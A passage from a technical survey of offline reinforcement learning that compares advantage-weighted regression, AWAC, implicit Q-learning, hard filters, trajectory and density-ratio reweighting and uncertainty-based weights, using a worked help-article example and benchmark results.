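As β falls, the policy's success rate as estimated from the log keeps rising. Its true success rate rises at first, then drops to half that of the clone, and the log doesn't show where the peak is. If the one customer who saw C had been dissatisfied, β = 0.1 would have given B 90% of the probability and the policy a true success rate of 0.63. Sharp weights are therefore not always harmful, but a large log contains many rarely tried actions, and some of them will have done well by chance.

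The right temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards, because β has the same units as the return. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) notes that reward scales vary widely even between similar tasks in one benchmark, and that earlier work had found large differences in performance between similar values of β. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) reports that the best temperature for extreme Q-learning, which uses exponentials in learning both the values and the policy, also varied considerably with the environment and the dataset.

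Programs usually cap the weights as well. Peng and colleagues used a maximum of 20, which would reduce C's share from 51% to 6% in the help-article log with β = 0.1.

### Averages and single returns

The calculation above gave every record of an action the same advantage, based on that action's average reward. If the advantage is based on each record's own return instead, then with β = 0.1 every success has a weight of exp(0.58/0.1) ≈ 330 and every failure a weight of exp(−0.42/0.1) ≈ 0.015. The failures then have almost no influence, and the policy chooses articles in proportion to their successes, 25 to 16 to 1, or about 60% A, 38% B and 2% C. Lowering β further hardly changes these shares.

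C's only record has a weight of 330 in both calculations, but the weights of the records it competes with change. Averaging the returns first gives each record of A a weight of 0.42, whereas using single returns gives A's records a mean weight of 110 because of its 25 successes. In general, the mean of an exponential is at least as large as the exponential of the mean, and the gap is widest for actions whose results vary a lot. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single observed return biases their exponentiated advantages, though they found the method effective anyway.

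In this example the bias happens to raise the true success rate, from 0.41 when the weights use averages to 0.46, because it increases the weight of A and B and leaves C with little influence. But A remains the most probable action at every temperature, although B succeeds twice as often. Weights based on single returns also favour risky actions. At β = 0.1, an action that always earns 0.6 gets a weight proportional to exp(6) ≈ 403. An action that earns 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise has a lower mean reward, but its average weight on the same scale is exp(10)/3 ≈ 7,300, about 18 times as large.

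### What happens without Z(s)

Z(s) divides every weight in a state by the same number, so leaving it out does not change which actions the policy prefers there, but it does change how much that state counts in training. The average advantage under μ is zero in every state, which makes Z(s) at least 1. It equals 1 where all the actions are equally good and is larger where they differ. Without the division by Z(s), a network that cannot fit every state perfectly will therefore fit best the states where the choice of action matters most. That seems desirable when the differences between actions are real, but lucky outcomes can also make Z(s) large. At β = 0.1 the help-article problem has Z ≈ 6.4, and half of that comes from the one record of C.

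Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, tested leaving out Z(s) on a simulated robot hand that trained on logged data and then practised. Final success rates rose from 84% to 98% at turning a pen, from 0% to 95% at opening a door and from 0% to 54% at moving an object. They argue that preserving the log's mix of states has little value, because the new policy's mix differs anyway, and that errors in estimating Z(s) add noise. The experiment supports the point about noise better than the point about states, because they estimated Z(s) from ten sampled actions and, by their formula, drew those actions from the current policy, whereas the derivation calls for an average over the behaviour policy.

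### From rewards to learned advantages

The omission of Z(s) also explains why subtracting V(s) from the return, the first change in this family of methods, mattered so much. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, turned robot control problems with immediate rewards into weighted regression. As Peng and colleagues describe the method, the weight is exp(R/β), where R is the return, without subtracting V(s). If the program divided by Z(s), subtracting V(s) would make no difference, because the factor exp(−V(s)/β) is the same for all actions in a state and would cancel. Without the division, states with high returns get far more weight than the rest. Suppose the typical return is 10 on an empty road and 5 in traffic. At β = 1, a typical record from the empty road then counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as one from traffic,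 even if the driver acted no better than usual.

Peng and colleagues' advantage-weighted regression (AWR) subtracts V(s) from the return. It also trains on stored data from many earlier policies, while reward-weighted regression normally discards data after one update. On a simulated two-legged walker, AWR reached a return of 5,813 and reward-weighted regression reached 406. When the team removed one component at a time, the stored data and the subtraction of V(s) mattered most. AWR could collect new data in those experiments. In a separate test on fixed logs of a million steps each, it matched or outperformed the policies that produced the logs.

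AWR has a weakness when no state occurs twice in the log, because the only action recorded for a state gets all of that state's weight, whatever its advantage. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proves that the AWR update on such a log produces a plain clone of the logged behaviour, provided the policy can treat every state separately. Such logs are realistic, since a camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice. Real networks avoid this result only to the extent that they treat similar states alike. In a small bit-flipping game, AWR began to fail with 8 bits, while a version that learned Q and weighted several possible actions in each state still did well with 30. That version draws the extra actions from the stored behaviour policy, which most logs of human decisions do not include.

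The advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) of Nair and colleagues replaces the observed returns with a learned Q. It trains Q(s,a) to match r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the current policy's choice in the next state. The advantages are therefore measured relative to the current policy instead of μ, and each improvement can build on the last. The method can also combine parts of different trajectories. However, a′ may be an action that never occurs in the log. Q(s′,a′) is then a guess, which the program uses to train other values.

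Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed that guess. Implicit Q-learning never evaluates an unlogged action. It estimates the value of the better logged actions by fitting V(s) to Q(s,a) with an asymmetric squared loss:

loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, so an error has weight τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when Q is below V. The value of V that minimises this loss is called an expectile. With τ = 0.5 it is the mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest Q among the logged actions. The algorithm then fits Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared loss, and extracts the policy with the same exponential weights as AWAC.

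Q and V are fitted separately to keep lucky outcomes from inflating V. In the help-article problem with τ = 0.9, V computed from the three observed success rates is 0.59. Applying the asymmetric loss directly to the individual rewards would give 0.87, far above what B achieves, because every lucky customer would count as evidence of a good action. The ordinary fit of Q first averages out this luck, except for C, which has only one outcome. As τ approaches 1, V therefore rises to C's observed rate of 1.

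Kostrikov and colleagues compared the methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets that scores a random policy at about 0 and an expert at about 100. These are averages of their results on nine locomotion datasets and six mazes:

| Method | Locomotion | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| AWAC | 50.1 | 18.0 |
| One-step method | 76.1 | 20.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 77.6 | 50.6 |
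| Implicit Q-learning | 76.9 | 63.0 |

The one-step method learns Q for the behaviour policy and improves that policy once. The data for the harder mazes contain few or no good complete routes, so a method has to join pieces of different trajectories. AWAC, the one-step method and implicit Q-learning all use exponential advantage weights, but their maze scores range from 18 to 63. Their settings differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the quality of the advantage estimates matters much more than the weighting formula.

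The formula has changed little since. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) uses capped exponential weights to train policies that trade off several goals, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gets its advantages from implicit Q-learning. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes changing which actions are imitated. It notes that AWR, AWAC and implicit Q-learning all imitate logged actions. Its own method first replaces each logged action with a nearby one that has a higher Q-value, then imitates the new action with exponential weights. This lets the policy go beyond the logged actions, but it relies on Q where there are no data.

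### Weights that reach zero

The weight exp(A/β) stays above zero however bad an action is, so many poor examples can still outweigh a few good ones. A hard filter gives an action a weight of 1 if its estimated advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. In the help-article log, it keeps the 24 records of B and the one record of C. The resulting policy chooses B 96% of the time and has a true success rate of 0.65, close to the best possible 0.67. Every record that passes the filter counts equally, so C's large apparent advantage gives it no extra weight. This also means that a filter cannot give an excellent action more weight than one that is barely above average.

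*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) compared filters with exponential weights capped at 20 and found small differences in most environments. Filters did better on simple tasks, perhaps because they remove poor actions more aggressively. The paper suggests that on harder tasks, filters can leave too little data to learn from. In a simulated humanoid running task, the ordinary filter kept 10 to 12% of the logged actions and a stricter one kept 2 to 5%. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* used binary filters for its main experiments because exponential weights were so sensitive to their settings.

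Zhu, Wang and Nagai (2025), in *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, use a weight between these two, the *q-exponential*:

w = [max(0, 1 + (1 − q) · A/β)]^(1/(1−q)), for q < 1

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary exponential. For smaller q, the weight is exactly zero when the advantage is below −β/(1 − q). Zhu and colleagues set q to 0, which gives max(0, 1 + A/β), a straight line cut off at zero. In the help-article problem with β = 0.1, the shares are 10% for A, 83% for B and 7% for C, and the true success rate is 0.60. At β = 0.05, A drops out and C gets only 8%, whereas the exponential gives it 97%. The linear growth limits the lucky record's influence, and the cutoff removes the poor actions. The paper's main comparisons test these weights together with a new two-stage policy, so they do not show how much the weights contribute.

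The cutoff is essential to this scheme. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for training video generators, also replaces exp(A/β) with 1 + A/β, but without a cutoff. It drops the 1 because a separate loss on real videos already provides ordinary imitation. The remaining weight is proportional to A and can be negative, so training pushes the model away from its worse samples, which goes beyond weighted imitation.

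### How poor actions still pull the policy

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, poor examples can also cause the policy to average good and bad actions into one that nobody took. Programs often represent the policy as a bell curve with a fixed width, centred on a predicted action m(s). Minimizing the weighted penalty −log π then minimizes the weighted squared distance between the logged actions and m(s), so the best m(s) is the weighted average of the logged actions.

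Hu (2025), in *CAWR*, gives a bound on this error. Call an action poor if its advantage is below some threshold, and let p be the share of poor actions in a state. Let m₊ be the prediction the program would learn from the good actions alone and m* the one it learns from all of them. Then

|m* − m₊| ≤ p · E₋[w · |a − m₊|] / E[w]

where E₋ is an average over the poor actions and E[w] is the mean weight of all actions. Suppose 80% of the drivers in some situation steered 30° to the right, with weight 0.5, and the other 20% went straight, which was better, with weight 3. The bound is 0.8 × 0.5 × 30° / 1.0 = 12°, and here the error is exactly that large. The policy steers 12° to the right.

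An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much reward such a compromise can lose. Their agent has to pass an obstacle on the left, for a reward of 1, or on the right, for a reward of 10, and the log contains more passes on the left. AWAC with a bell-curve policy earned 2.43 on average, partly because it often chose actions in between and hit the obstacle. A mixture of several bell curves avoided the collisions but still often went left, and earned 4.39. Their method, which first learns a compact representation of the high-advantage actions, earned the full 10.

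Hu also objects to the target π* itself. Because it includes the factor μ, a good action that the behaviour policy almost never took can remain unlikely even when its advantage is large. Hu proves that π* can be arbitrarily far from a policy proportional to exp(A/β) alone. However, μ also limits the weight on rare actions that look good only because of luck, and rarity alone doesn't show which actions those are. In the help-article problem with β = 0.1, removing μ would raise C's share from 51% to 96%.

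CAWR, or corruption-averse advantage-weighted regression, makes two changes to implicit Q-learning. The first replaces the squared distance with a loss that grows more slowly for actions far from the policy's prediction. Hu tries the absolute distance, the Huber loss (squared nearby, linear further away) and two new losses, Skew and Flat, whose pull on the prediction weakens with distance. With the absolute distance, the best prediction is the weighted median. In the steering example, the good action has 60% of the weight, so the policy drives straight. If 90% of the drivers had swerved, the poor action would have 60% of the weight, and the policy would swerve by the full 30°. These losses protect against unusual actions, so they can fail when poor actions are common.

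The second change samples high-advantage examples more often when training the policy, while the value functions still train on uniform samples. Hu does not correct the weights for this resampling, so the advantage counts twice. In the simplest version, the method draws each example with probability proportional to exp(A/β) and then weights it by exp(A/β) again. Apart from caps and outdated estimates, this is equivalent to halving the temperature β.

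Hu tested CAWR on nine D4RL locomotion datasets. Compared with Hu's own run of implicit Q-learning, the absolute loss alone raised the average score by 0.2 points, resampling alone by 8.8 and the two together by 10.5. Most of the improvement came from three datasets. On one of these, medium-quality data for a one-legged hopping robot, the score rose from 60.4 to 85.5.

The Flat loss was much less predictable. In a separate test on the same hopping data, with advantages learned beforehand, it scored 76 without resampling and between 30 and 96 with resampling, depending on how the program set the sampling priorities. Three of the six Flat results with resampling (30, 47 and 52) were lower than the 62 that plain cloning reached, although Hu concludes that resampling improves the scores whatever the loss or priority.

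The baseline is also doubtful, because Hu's run of implicit Q-learning scored almost the same as behaviour cloning on all nine datasets, and below the published scores on five of the six for which Hu lists them. On a mixture of medium and expert data for a running robot, it scored 62.6, against 62.0 for cloning and a published 86.7. Nearly equal weights would produce this pattern, and a lower temperature might have fixed it without any resampling. The version of resampling in the main results also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which acts as another change of temperature. Hu's tables include no run of ordinary advantage weighting at a lower temperature, so the effect of resampling cannot be separated from that of temperature. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that single implementation choices, such as leaving out reward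 normalisation, can lower implicit Q-learning's total score by 14 to 17%.

Each result comes from only three random seeds, and the reported score is the highest a run had reached so far. That measure favours methods whose performance fluctuates, and an offline learner could not use it to choose a policy because it requires testing each policy in the environment. The tests also left out D4RL's random datasets and its data from policies still in training, where poor actions should be most common and Hu's argument should matter most.

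## Weighting whole trajectories in datasets full of poor behaviour

Hu's tests did not include datasets with random or half-trained behaviour, which resemble many real logs. Good behaviour is usually harder to collect than poor behaviour, so a log may hold thousands of mediocre trajectories and only a few excellent ones. Researchers call such a dataset *imbalanced*. One way to handle the imbalance is to give every step of a good trajectory more weight, whatever learning method follows.

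### The pull of the majority

Many offline methods choose the policy that maximises

estimated return − κ · (average of C(s,a) over the log)

where C penalises the policy for departing from the logged action and κ sets the strength of the penalty. TD3+BC, a widely used method of this kind, takes C to be the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. The penalty keeps the policy away from actions that the log does not contain, where Q is a guess. But it treats all records alike, so the majority decides where the policy is pulled.

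Suppose 95% of drivers swerved by 30° and 5% drove straight on, which was better. The average squared distance from their steering angles is smallest at 0.95 × 30° = 28.5°. If the estimated return falls with the square of the steering angle m and the penalty's strength κ is 1, the policy minimises m² + (m − 28.5)² and swerves by 14°. Setting κ to 0.1 reduces the swerve to 2.6°, but then the penalty does little to restrain the policy wherever Q is wrong. If the penalty covered only the 5% who drove straight, the policy would drive straight at any κ. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that lowering the penalty's strength often worked less well than reweighting the data.

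### Room for improvement

Reweighting can help only if some trajectories are much better than the average one. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, measure this with the *positive-sided variance* of the returns:

PSV = average of [max(0, Gᵢ − Ḡ)]²

Here Gᵢ is the return of trajectory i and Ḡ is the mean return. Trajectories below the mean contribute zero. If a share p of the trajectories have a return of 1 and the rest have 0, the PSV is p(1 − p)². The PSV is 0.045 for a log with 5% successes and 0.0024 for a log with 5% failures, although the ordinary variance is 0.0475 in both. Imitating only the successes would raise the mean return by 0.95 in the first log and by 0.05 in the second.

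PSV peaks at p = 1/3 and shrinks towards zero as good trajectories become rarer, even though the gap between them and the average widens. In the paper's data for a one-legged hopping robot, a log with 5% expert data has a PSV of 0.0014, and reweighting raised the score of a cloned policy from 0.04 to 0.97, where 1 is expert level. A log from a single medium-quality policy has a PSV nearly five times as high, but reweighting raised the score only from 0.52 to 0.56. PSV is therefore more informative for comparing datasets with similar mean returns, where the gain from reweighting did grow with PSV.

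PSV also does not distinguish high returns due to better actions from high returns due to luck. The help-article log has a PSV of 0.42 × 0.58² ≈ 0.14. It would have the same PSV if all three articles had a success rate of 0.42, so that the choice between them made no difference.

### Sampling by return or by advantage

The first remedy draws trajectories with unequal probabilities wᵢ. Treat each trajectory as the work of its own small policy, so that the reweighted log represents a mixture of these policies. If the environment is deterministic, each policy's expected return is simply Gᵢ, and the mixture's is Σ wᵢGᵢ. Maximising that sum alone would put all the weight on the single best trajectory. Hong and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards spreading the weight out:

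maximise Σ wᵢGᵢ − β Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1

The Lagrangian calculation used for advantage weights gives wᵢ proportional to exp(Gᵢ/β). This is *return weighting*. If trajectories start from different states, some returns are high only because the start was favourable. *Advantage weighting* of trajectories subtracts the expected return from the initial state, which a linear regression on the logged returns estimates:

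wᵢ ∝ exp([Gᵢ − V(s₀)]/β)

Every step in a trajectory gets the trajectory's weight, so the method changes the mix of states as well as the mix of actions. Weighting individual actions by advantage does not change the mix of states.

If five of 100 trajectories have a return of 1 and the other 95 have a return of 0, then at β = 0.2 each good trajectory has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a poor one. The five good trajectories get 89% of the weight, and the mean return of the reweighted log rises from 0.05 to 0.89. The effective sample size, n_eff, falls from 100 to 6.4 trajectories. The paper's bound on the error of Σ wᵢGᵢ grows as 1/√n_eff, so the estimate is reliable only if the weight is not too concentrated.

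To test the method, the team mixed trajectories of random behaviour with 1, 5, 10 or 50% from a medium or expert policy, for four simulated walking and running robots. That made 32 datasets. These are the average scores of cloned policies on the expert mixtures for the four robots, computed from the paper's results:

| Expert data | Equal weights | Best 10% of trajectories only | Advantage-weighted sampling |
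|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Return weighting did about as well, probably because these robots always start in nearly the same position. Conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC improved too. With 1% expert data, cloning still failed, presumably because there was too little good behaviour to learn from at any weight. These mixtures were designed to be difficult, but on 30 ordinary benchmark datasets, weighted and equal sampling scored about the same.

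### When a high return was luck

The argument for these weights assumes that a trajectory's return equals the expected return of the policy behind it. The appendix of the same paper gives a counterexample in which one action always earns 0.6 and another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Keeping only the records with a return above 0.8 leaves only those where the risky action earned 1. The reweighted log therefore has an average return of 1, but a policy that imitates it always chooses the risky action and earns 0.5 on average. Trajectory weighting thus has the same bias towards risky actions as action weights based on single returns.

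Hong and colleagues responded with an experiment on three classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, in which they replaced the agent's action with a random one 10% of the time. Both kinds of weighting still outperformed equal sampling when combined with conservative Q-learning. This supports the method for mild noise, but it is not a hard test of the objection. Repeated disturbances within an episode partly cancel out, whereas a single event can decide the outcome for a patient or a customer.

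A better baseline reduces the problem when the log contains several attempts at the same task. *HarnessMDP* compares each trajectory's return with the mean return for its task, so an easy task does not raise the weight of every attempt at it. Luck within a task can still affect the weights.

### Good segments in poor trajectories

A single weight per trajectory also gives its good and bad parts the same weight. Suppose three kinds of trajectory pass through the same state halfway. The first kind earns 10 before that state and 0 after it, the second earns 0 and then 10, and the third earns 6 and then 6. The third has the highest return, 12, so it gets the largest weight. But a policy that followed the first kind up to the shared state and the second kind after it would earn 20.

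In the second 2023 paper, Hong and colleagues ran implicit Q-learning on six maze datasets from D4RL. It averaged 63.9 with equal weights and 47.0 with advantage-weighted trajectories. In one of the largest mazes, the score fell from 43.3 to 9.3. They describe weighted and equal sampling as on par across the original D4RL datasets, but weighting did worse on these mazes, probably because the failed trajectories contain some of the pieces that a learner has to join in the harder ones.

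Qing, Liu and colleagues object more generally in *A2PO* that weighting by advantage makes diverse training data less diverse. Their method keeps all the data and gives the policy the advantage as an extra input. The policy learns during training which actions go with which advantage, and afterwards it is given the highest advantage as input to produce the matching actions. In a toy problem with two goals, where most of the recorded jumps failed, this method came close to the best return, while LAPO, an advantage-weighted method, did poorly.

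### Choosing weights for single transitions

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* proposes *density-ratio weighting*, which gives each transition its own weight. The weight w(s,a) is the frequency of a state-action pair in an imagined better dataset divided by its frequency in the real one. The method chooses the weights that maximise the average of w(s,a)·r(s,a), which is the average reward in the imagined dataset.

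Without a further constraint, the program would put the weight on highly rewarded steps even if no policy could reach them repeatedly. The imagined dataset must therefore satisfy the balance equation for visits. The starting states in that equation cannot be identified from partial recordings, so Hong and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes them and leaves only arrivals from other states. They also add a KL penalty, the average of w log w, to keep the weights from concentrating on a few rare transitions.

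If the constraint held exactly, the same Lagrangian method would give

w(s,a) ∝ exp([r + ν(s′) − ν(s)]/λ_K)

where λ_K is the strength of the KL penalty, ν is a multiplier for each state, and ν(s′) is averaged over the possible next states. The multiplier plays the part of V, so the bracket is an advantage and λ_K is its temperature. The result is again an exponential advantage weight. This time it applies to the joint frequencies of states and actions, so it can favour a good second half without favouring the first half that preceded it in the log.

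In practice, the team trains two networks, one for the state's part of the weight and one for the action's part, to maximise the average over logged transitions of

w(s,a)·r − λ_F·[w(s′) − w(s,a)]² − λ_K·w(s,a) log w(s,a)

The middle term replaces the balance constraint with a stricter penalty. If three equally common routes lead into one state and have weights of 3, 0 and 0, their average is 1, so a weight of 1 on the state satisfies the constraint exactly. But the penalty is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, because it averages the squared difference between each route's weight and the state's weight. The penalty therefore discourages weighting one route above others that lead to the same state, although joining good segments often requires this.

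The method still passed a test designed around this problem. The team generated 1,000 trajectories through a grid of four rooms, none of which took the best route to the goal. Weighting the data by density ratio brought its visits close to those of the optimal policy, but weighting by trajectory did not. On the six mazes, density-ratio weighting averaged between 61 and 62 when it began from equal sampling, nearly the same as with no weighting. It averaged 48.7 when it began from advantage-weighted trajectories, so the transition weights did not make up for the harm done by the trajectory weights.

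### Results on 72 imbalanced datasets

The main experiments used three groups of data:

- 32 datasets with the same mixtures as before, in which all trajectories start from similar states.
- 32 datasets of segments, each 10 to 50 steps long, that the team cut from those trajectories to imitate recordings with varied starting points.
- 8 small datasets of 50,000 steps, a twentieth of the usual size, with 10% better data.

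Each learner trained for a million steps with three random seeds. The density-ratio weights multiplied the losses for the value functions as well as the policy. In a side test on two datasets, weighting only the penalty scored slightly lower. For each large group, the table gives the plain average of the published scores, on the D4RL scale, across the 16 datasets with 5 or 10% better data. The last column combines density-ratio weights with advantage-weighted sampling.

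| Learner | Starting states | Equal weights | Advantage-weighted trajectories | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | Similar | 25.0 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Varied | 22.2 | 36.8 | 55.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Similar | 48.5 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Varied | 35.3 | 56.1 | 61.0 |

When trajectories start from similar states, sampling whole trajectories provides nearly all of the gain. In that setting, density-ratio weighting alone beat equal weights but did not beat trajectory weighting. It has an advantage over trajectory weighting when the starting states vary. According to the paper, this is because a poor policy can then earn a high return by starting close to success. Subtracting the estimated value of the starting state, V(s₀), from the return should correct for this, but the regression that estimates V has only short, truncated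 returns to learn from.

The varying lengths of the segments are a further handicap. A policy earning 3 per step for 10 steps has a return of 30, while one earning 1 per step for 50 steps has a return of 50. V(s₀) cannot correct for this because the initial state cannot be used to predict how long the recording will last. Dividing each return by the number of steps might have helped, but the paper has no such baseline. Part of the density-ratio method's lead may therefore come from how the team cut the data into segments.

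The averages also hide failures. On segments from HalfCheetah, a running robot, the combined method scored lower than equal weights with both learners, 27 against 35 with conservative Q-learning and 14 against 22 with implicit Q-learning. On walking-robot segments with 5% expert data, conservative Q-learning scored 0.7 with the combined method and 85.3 when trained only on the trajectories with the highest returns. In the small datasets, the density-ratio variants clearly beat trajectory weighting when used with conservative Q-learning but only matched it with the other two learners.

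The method is very sensitive to its settings. On one hopping dataset, raising λ_K from 0.2 to 1 cut the score from 65 to 16. Hong and colleagues chose the settings by testing policies in the simulator on some of the same datasets, which a real offline learner could not do. Weights computed as in the earlier method OptiDICE, which solves nearly the same problem, gave lower scores in 10 of 11 completed runs on four hopping datasets. The benefit evidently depends on the optimisation details as well as the principle, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee. They also used small networks, with two layers of 256 units, and larger networks sometimes remove the need for reweighting.

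### Habits that spread with good outcomes

Trajectory weights, like action weights, also promote habits that merely accompany good outcomes. The covariance result in *HarnessMDP* gives the exact size of the effect. Let Ψ be any property of a trajectory, for example 1 if the driver did something and 0 otherwise, and let E be the average over the original log. The weighted average of Ψ is E[wΨ]/E[w], so the change is

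ΔΨ = E[wΨ]/E[w] − E[Ψ]
 = (E[wΨ] − E[w]·E[Ψ]) / E[w] = Cov(w,Ψ) / E[w]

The reward affects training only through the weights. Suppose a log has 100 drives, of which 10 are good and have weight 10, while the other 90 have weight 1. One driver, who always taps the brake twice before setting off, made eight of the good drives and 12 of the others. The habit occurs in 20% of the log, but its share of the weighted log is (8 × 10 + 12)/190 ≈ 48%. With E[wΨ] = 0.92 and E[w] = 1.9, the formula gives the same increase, (0.92 − 1.9 × 0.2)/1.9 ≈ 0.28. A policy trained on these weights would tap the brake far more often, although tapping itself was never rewarded.

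Concentrated weights can also spread a habit by chance. If a habit with frequency p is unrelated to the weights, its weighted share typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n_eff). With p = 0.2 and the effective sample size n_eff = 6.4 from the earlier example, the typical difference is about 16 percentage points.

*HarnessMDP* trained its controller with exponential weights based on the outcomes of whole trajectories. The controller decides when a language-model agent should take actions such as retrieving information, checking its work or submitting an answer. Across six kinds of task, the number of episodes with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080, with no separate reward for checking. The scoring rules for coding did include checking, but 81 of the 113 episodes came from the other five kinds of task.

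Checking may have spread partly because it accompanied success rather than caused it. When the researchers forced the original controller to check before every submission, accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +0.3 points across eight settings, whereas the learned controller gained 10 to 18 points in the three where it did best. The researchers suggest that the learned controller checks when checking is useful. In research tasks, premature submission also rose by 25 points, which they say cancelled the benefit of more checking. The covariance formula describes the reweighted log exactly, but a trained controller only approximates the behaviour in that log, and its own actions then determine which states it reaches. These results therefore illustrate the formula but don't test it.

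### When several policies disagree

A log from several sources can be hard to learn from even if none of them is bad, because a penalty for departing from the data pulls the policy towards the average of their actions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, call this constraint conflict. Their *adaptive weighted constraint* uses neither returns nor advantages as weights. It favours logged actions close to what the current policy π would do anyway:

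w(s,a) = 1 / (|π(s) − a|² + ε)

The small constant ε limits the largest weight. The method rescales the weights within each state to sum to 1 and drops actions whose rescaled weight is below a threshold. A separate network then learns the weighted geometric median of the remaining actions, which is the point with the smallest total weighted distance to them. The policy maximises Q while staying near that point.

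In an earlier example, 80% of drivers swerved 30° to the right and 20% drove straight on. If the current policy steers 5° to the right, driving straight has 86% of the total weight, and the constraint pulls the policy straight. If it steers 20°, swerving has 94%, and the constraint pulls it to 30°. In both cases the constraint pulls the policy towards an action that some drivers took, rather than a compromise between the two. But the weights only reinforce the action the policy already leans towards, so Q has to move the policy towards the better action first.

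The method had the best average score on five of nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with ten random seeds. All nine contain medium-quality data, some of it mixed with expert data or data from earlier in training, so the experiment does not test logs that are 95% random. In continuous tasks, almost no state occurs twice, so the formula gives the only action in a state a rescaled weight of 1, whatever the policy. The weights would have an effect only if actions from different states were grouped together. The paper trains its network on batches of records but does not explain how it does this grouping.

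## Epistemic uncertainty as a weight

Returns and advantages are estimates, but none of the weights based on them so far depends on how much data supports each estimate. Plain advantage weights favour article C in the help-article log because its only record was a success. A measure of epistemic uncertainty would be high here, because the success rate comes from one customer. A weight can use this measure to reduce the influence of uncertain examples on training, because they may be wrong, or to increase it, because the model may learn more from them. Pessimism instead lowers the estimated values and leaves the weights unchanged.

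### Missing data and random outcomes

In the help-article problem, Bayes' rule gives the uncertainty exactly. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k successes in n trials, its estimate of the success rate is

m = (k + 1)/(n + 2), with variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3)

This variance is epistemic and shrinks as n grows. Even if the learner knew the success rate, the next customer's response would still be random, and that part of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The two add up:

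total variance = variance of the expected outcome + expected variance of the outcome

| Article | Records | Estimate m | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 0.34 | 0.003 | 0.221 | 0.224 |
| B | 24 | 0.65 | 0.008 | 0.218 | 0.226 |
| C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.222 |

The epistemic part of the variance is 19 times as large for C as for A, but the total variance is almost the same for all three articles, so a weight based on the total would hardly distinguish C from the others.

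Neural networks have no such formula, so the usual method is to approximate epistemic uncertainty with an *ensemble*, several copies of the Q-network that start from different random parameters and often train on different random samples of the log. The copies agree where data are plentiful because they fit the same examples. Where data are scarce, their predictions depend on their starting parameters, so the standard deviation across copies serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with ten networks trained on 60 points in a plane, whose disagreement rises smoothly with distance from the points.

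An ordinary Q-network predicts only the average return, so an ensemble of Q-networks does not measure aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with an ensemble of ten predictors that each output quantiles of the return. The epistemic estimate is the variance between predictors at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric estimate is the spread of the quantiles after averaging the predictors.

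*Dropout* can replace an ensemble and takes less compute. It switches off a random part of a single network for each prediction, and the variance over many predictions replaces the disagreement between networks as the measure of uncertainty. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use 100 predictions. When they removed half of the positions from a log of a simulated lunar lander, the estimated uncertainty was higher in the missing half. They also compared the logged actions of an expert walking robot with random actions in the same states. The random action had the higher uncertainty in about 85% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training is a harder test than random actions because the policy learns to choose actions with high estimated values, including some whose estimates are high only because of the network's errors.

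### How the estimates fail

The networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. If every network fits C's one success exactly, they all predict a success rate of 1 and the estimated uncertainty is zero. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues describe similar cases where the networks start from the same parameters or share biases that make them learn in the same way. To correct for this, they add the squared distance between the average prediction and the training target to the uncertainty estimate. That distance also includes some random noise because individual targets are noisy.

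A less obvious failure comes from shared targets. Many Q-learning methods use the whole ensemble to compute one cautious target r + γQ(s′,a′), for example by using the mean of the members' predictions minus their standard deviation, and train every member on it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proves that, for extremely wide networks, this can make the final estimate higher than it would be without any caution. The cause is that networks generalise, so changing the output for one action also changes it for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. For example, if a change to one action's value changes another's by −0.5 times as much, subtracting 2 from the first adds 1 to the second.

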